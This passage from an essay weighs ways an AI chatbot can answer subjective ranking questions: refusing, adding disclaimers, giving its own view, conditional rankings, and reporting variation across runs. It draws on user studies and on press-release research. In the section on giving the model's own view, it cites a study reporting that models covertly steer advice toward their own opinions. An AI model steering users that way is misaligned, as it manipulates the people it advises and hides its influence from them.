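Changing the subject is not always neutral either. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model asked how much a government should spend on schools may seem to endorse the current figure just by stating it. Similarly, a model that answers "Who is the greatest player?" with the fact that C has won the most titles sounds as if it is choosing C.

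The main objection is that people like refusals even less than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each rated 18 AI responses to questions on subjects such as health and law. Those who saw refusals were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

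Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When 2 of the 18 responses were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, but it made no significant difference when there were 4. Refusing didn't make a system seem more careful either, since people rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

The questions in the experiment had correct answers, so people may react differently when a model declines to name the greatest player. The AI in the experiment wrote that it had found too little information or conflicting information. That explanation would not suit a ranking question, because it suggests that better information would settle the matter. A more accurate reason is that the answer depends on the criteria, but a model that explains this and lists the criteria has nearly given a conditional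 answer. People may also prefer this, since *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that partial answers drew the least negative reactions and direct refusals the most negative.

### Adding a disclaimer

A ranking with a disclaimer gives users what they asked for and reminds them that the model can be wrong. The disclaimer is also easy to add, because a company can put the same line under every answer.

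However, readers who see "AI can make mistakes" learn only that the answer may be wrong and that they should perhaps check it. They don't learn that the ranking is subjective or what in it they could disagree with.

Evidence on whether disclaimers work is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) summarises research in which disclaimers made some people more cautious but often had no effect on experienced users. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short advisory texts with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

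That result is hard to interpret, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the bold version. One participant's comment is more informative. This person said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the text. A disclaimer meant to lower trust could therefore raise it for some readers.

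### Giving the model's own view

"I'd pick A" is clearly an opinion, and readers can reject the reason given for it. If the reason is A's brilliant peak, a fan who values a long career more can see where they disagree.

Stating a view may also be more honest than appearing to have none. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, from cancelling student debt to choosing software. The researchers told the models which way a user leaned, then measured how much the advice depended on the user's position and how much on the model's own. They report that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions. If a model's preference affects its answer, users can allow for it more easily when they know what it is.

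One objection to a model giving an opinion is that it creates a false impression of a settled taste. Another is that it may change more minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants and tested constant disagreement rather than an opinion offered once. A chatbot that always agreed with people also took a side, but only 33% of its users changed their opinion.

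### Naming the criteria

A conditional ranking tells readers which choice decides the order and leaves that choice to them. Suppose that each player has a score out of 10 for peak, longevity and titles. The last three columns show the totals when one criterion gets a weight of 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each:

| Player | Peak | Longevity | Titles | Total if peak counts double | Total if longevity counts double | Total if titles count double |
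|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 7 | **8.25** | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.00 | **8.25** | 7.75 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7.75 | 7.75 | **8.50** |

For example, A's total when peak counts double is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 = 8.25. Each player comes first under one of the weightings, although their scores never change.

With equal weights on the three criteria, B and C tie on 8 and A comes last with 7.67, though A wins when peak counts double. If every way of dividing the weight among the criteria is equally likely, A wins about 26% of the time, B 35% and C 38%.

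A conditional answer can still include some unhedged rankings. A fourth player with scores of 6, 5 and 6 would rank below A, B and C whatever the weights, because each of them scores higher on every criterion.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already ranks countries this way in its *Better Life Index*. Users rate the importance of 11 aspects of life from 0 to 10, and the index converts the ratings into weights. If a user rates education and skills 10 and the other ten aspects 5, education and skills gets a weight of 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. Every aspect starts at 5, so users who don't change the ratings see a ranking based on the OECD's choice of equal weights.

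Real rankings can depend on the weights much less than the three-player example does. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, examined the original version of the index, which covered 34 countries. They found that 16 of the countries could each come first under some set of weights, so many governments could have produced a flattering ranking. But when they tried more than 430 million random sets of weights, Canada, Australia or Sweden came first in 96% of them. In about half of the pairs of countries they compared, no choice of weights could reverse the order.

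"It depends on your criteria" can also mislead people if nearly all criteria lead to the same few winners. A good conditional answer would include how much the order depends on the weight given to each criterion, and which weights change it.

The main objection is that stating conditions shows only part of the judgment. The model still chose the three criteria and left out others, such as sportsmanship. It may also have made up the scores. Even with real data, the scores depend on how they are calculated. The original index scored each country relative to the best and worst, so Mexico got 0 for leisure time although it was only about two hours a week behind the best countries.

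Conditions also make an answer longer. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting every reasonable view can overwhelm readers and make weak views look as credible as strong ones. Some people may just want a name. In the refusal experiment, Nahar and colleagues measured how much participants disliked ambiguity, partly by asking if they disliked questions "which could be answered in many different ways". Those who disliked it more gave lower ratings to systems that refused. They might also dislike a list of conditions, though the experiment didn't test that.

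### Reporting how the answers vary

A model could report how its answers vary across runs instead of giving a verdict. Other people can check that report by repeating the test. If the model puts A first in 62 of 100 runs, readers learn that a single answer would have been partly luck.

The count measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer has merit. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for A's share is about 52% to 72%. If A kept the same share over 10,000 runs, the interval would shrink to about 61% to 63%. The extra runs would give researchers a much more precise estimate of how often the model picks A, but no more evidence about who the greatest player is.

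A model can give the same answer every time and still contradict other models. *MillStone* (2025) tested models on contested issues, including whether the United States should keep its penny in circulation. Seven models overwhelmingly favoured getting rid of it, while Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B favoured keeping it in every trial.

Consistency is a weak guide to accuracy even when a question has a correct answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected by asking models each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer errors, but they can still repeat them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that when leading models missed a question on the American law school entrance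 test, they typically chose the same wrong answer five times out of five.

A count also applies only to the model and the prompt that produced it. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT and Claude were given 215 shopping-related prompts and disagreed about which brands to recommend roughly two thirds of the time. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models about disputed inventions and found that inventors from some less powerful countries came up more often when the question was in the language associated with their country. The language made almost no difference for famous claimants, such as the Wright brothers.

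Asking several chatbots gives a broader picture, but their answers are not independent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They still found some similarity after allowing for that, and leave open whether the wider claim is true.

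A model could instead report how human opinion varies. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three goals from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model can cover the range of reasonable views, follow a particular perspective faithfully, or match the share of people who hold each view. Only the last goal requires data on how common each view is. The model would need to cite a poll for this, because picking A in 62% of its runs doesn't show that 62% of fans would pick A.

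The poll also needs a defined population. Suppose 80% of older fans and 20% of younger fans prefer A to B. If the two groups are the same size, overall support for A is 50%. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers to show that a model could swap the two groups' views and still get the overall figure right.

Popularity also differs from merit, and fans may favour players they have seen recently. Reporting which criteria people care about might be more useful. For example, *What matters the most to people* analyses the weights that nearly 130,000 users of an OECD index chose. A similar survey of fans could show how many value titles over peak performance, which would help readers understand why they disagree.

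### What survives a screenshot

A careful answer can lose its care when someone crops it or turns it into a headline. These are plausible headlines for the five answers:

| Kind of answer | Possible headline | What the headline leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "ChatGPT won't name the greatest player" | Any reason for refusing |
| Ranking with a disclaimer | "ChatGPT ranks A the greatest player" | The disclaimer |
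| The model's own view | "ChatGPT picks A" | The reason for the choice |
| Conditional ranking | "ChatGPT: C is the greatest if titles matter most" | The criteria that favour A and B |
| Report of variation | "A wins 62% of AI votes" | That a single model cast all the votes |

The refusal keeps its meaning best when quoted because it names no winner. The conditional ranking keeps its meaning only if each winner is in the same sentence as the criterion that puts them first. If the model writes "C is the greatest" and explains the condition in the next paragraph, anyone can quote the claim without the explanation. The report of variation may be misunderstood even when its percentage is quoted correctly, because readers can mistake how often the model picks someone for a share of votes.

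Research on science news offers the closest evidence on which cautious wording survives. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original research papers and 668 news stories. Between 33% and 40% of the relevant press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim:

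| Type of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the source. But the study was observational, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

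*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a study that found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Some received both suggestions, and a control group received neither. The press offices could reject any suggestion.

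The randomised comparison found little difference between the groups. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested better claims and 52% when they hadn't, a small but statistically significant difference. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of news stories when the researchers had suggested them and 10% when they hadn't, which could be due to chance. The groups' press releases ended up much alike because many press offices had already started writing more cautiously and some rejected the suggestions.

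Adams and colleagues then compared press releases by what they contained. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. News stories included a separate caveat in 20% of cases when the press release had one and in about 1% when it didn't. Journalists seem to keep caution more often when it is part of the claim than when it is in a separate sentence, although this comparison was no longer randomised.

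In the trial, cautious press releases were about as likely to make the news as others, and Sumner and colleagues found no clear sign that exaggeration attracted more stories.

The comparison with chatbots works best when a ranking reaches the press through an announcement. The University of Oxford's announcement about ChatGPT's views of places, for example, didn't mention the forced choice, and several news reports didn't explain it either. The comparison is weaker for someone who posts a screenshot to win an argument, because that person doesn't have a journalist's professional reasons to be accurate and can keep asking until the chatbot picks their favourite.

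A condition is also harder to fit into a headline than scientific caution. A headline writer can show that a cause is uncertain with the word "may", but "if titles matter most to you" takes a whole clause, so the writer has more reason to cut it.

### Whether rankings need a signal of their own

A model may need to mark a ranking as opinion more clearly than it marks other opinions, because a ranking doesn't look like one. "I think A is the greatest" is clearly a judgment, but "1. A, 2. B, 3. C" has the same form as a league table. The list also leaves out the criteria and is easy to quote.

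University rankings show how readily people accept this form. In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) wrote that the media routinely take these rankings at face value, although the results depend on the indicators and weights chosen. They found that the rankings could not support firm conclusions about individual universities or countries, but that comparisons of large regions were more reliable. One ranking put King's College London 35th in the world while another put it 42nd in the United Kingdom, according to an article on UnHerd. The two results seem incompatible, but a reader who saw only one would have no reason to question it.

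There are good arguments against reminding people that opinions differ. People who ask who the greatest player is usually know that fans have argued about it for decades, so they would learn nothing from the reminder. If it appeared under every list, people might get annoyed and then stop noticing it. Labeling only rankings could also lead people to mistake unlabeled opinions, such as a view on taxes, for facts. And some rankings barely depend on the criteria, as the comparisons between OECD countries show.

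These objections are convincing against a standard label but much weaker against naming the criterion. Readers may know that "best" is a matter of opinion but not that a particular list counted peak twice as much as longevity. "A, if peak matters most" gives them that information in a few words, and because the wording changes with the question, they have less reason to skip it. Rankings therefore need to name their criterion more than they need an extra warning. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers would notice the difference.

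### Taste, people, candidates and products

How a model should answer also depends on how much harm a bad answer could do. A poor choice of greatest player or best burger does little harm, so it's enough for a chatbot to name its pick and the main criterion behind it. A user who wants a playful answer shouldn't have to read a long explanation first.

Rankings of people and groups can hurt people who never asked to be ranked. A conditional ranking of the laziest towns would still insult the people who live in them, and make the insult look more carefully reasoned. A model would do better to refuse the ranking, offer a narrower fact such as average working hours, and explain that this doesn't measure laziness. Refusing is easier to justify here than for a ranking of footballers, because the user loses little and other people avoid harm.

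A model can compare political candidates' records and their positions on the issues a voter cares about. Choosing an overall winner depends on how much each of these matters, which only the voter can decide. Counting repeated answers would be especially misleading, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 very consistently picked opposite parties in Convovo's test.

Ranking products depends on both taste and facts, and the facts can matter a great deal. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, by CHOICE, an Australian consumer group with its own laboratory, reports that chatbots recommended poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous items. A model shouldn't answer "It depends on what you value" about a baby's cot that has failed a safety test. It should first check safety and performance, cite the tests and their dates, and remove the products that fail. The buyer can then weigh price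 against size or appearance.
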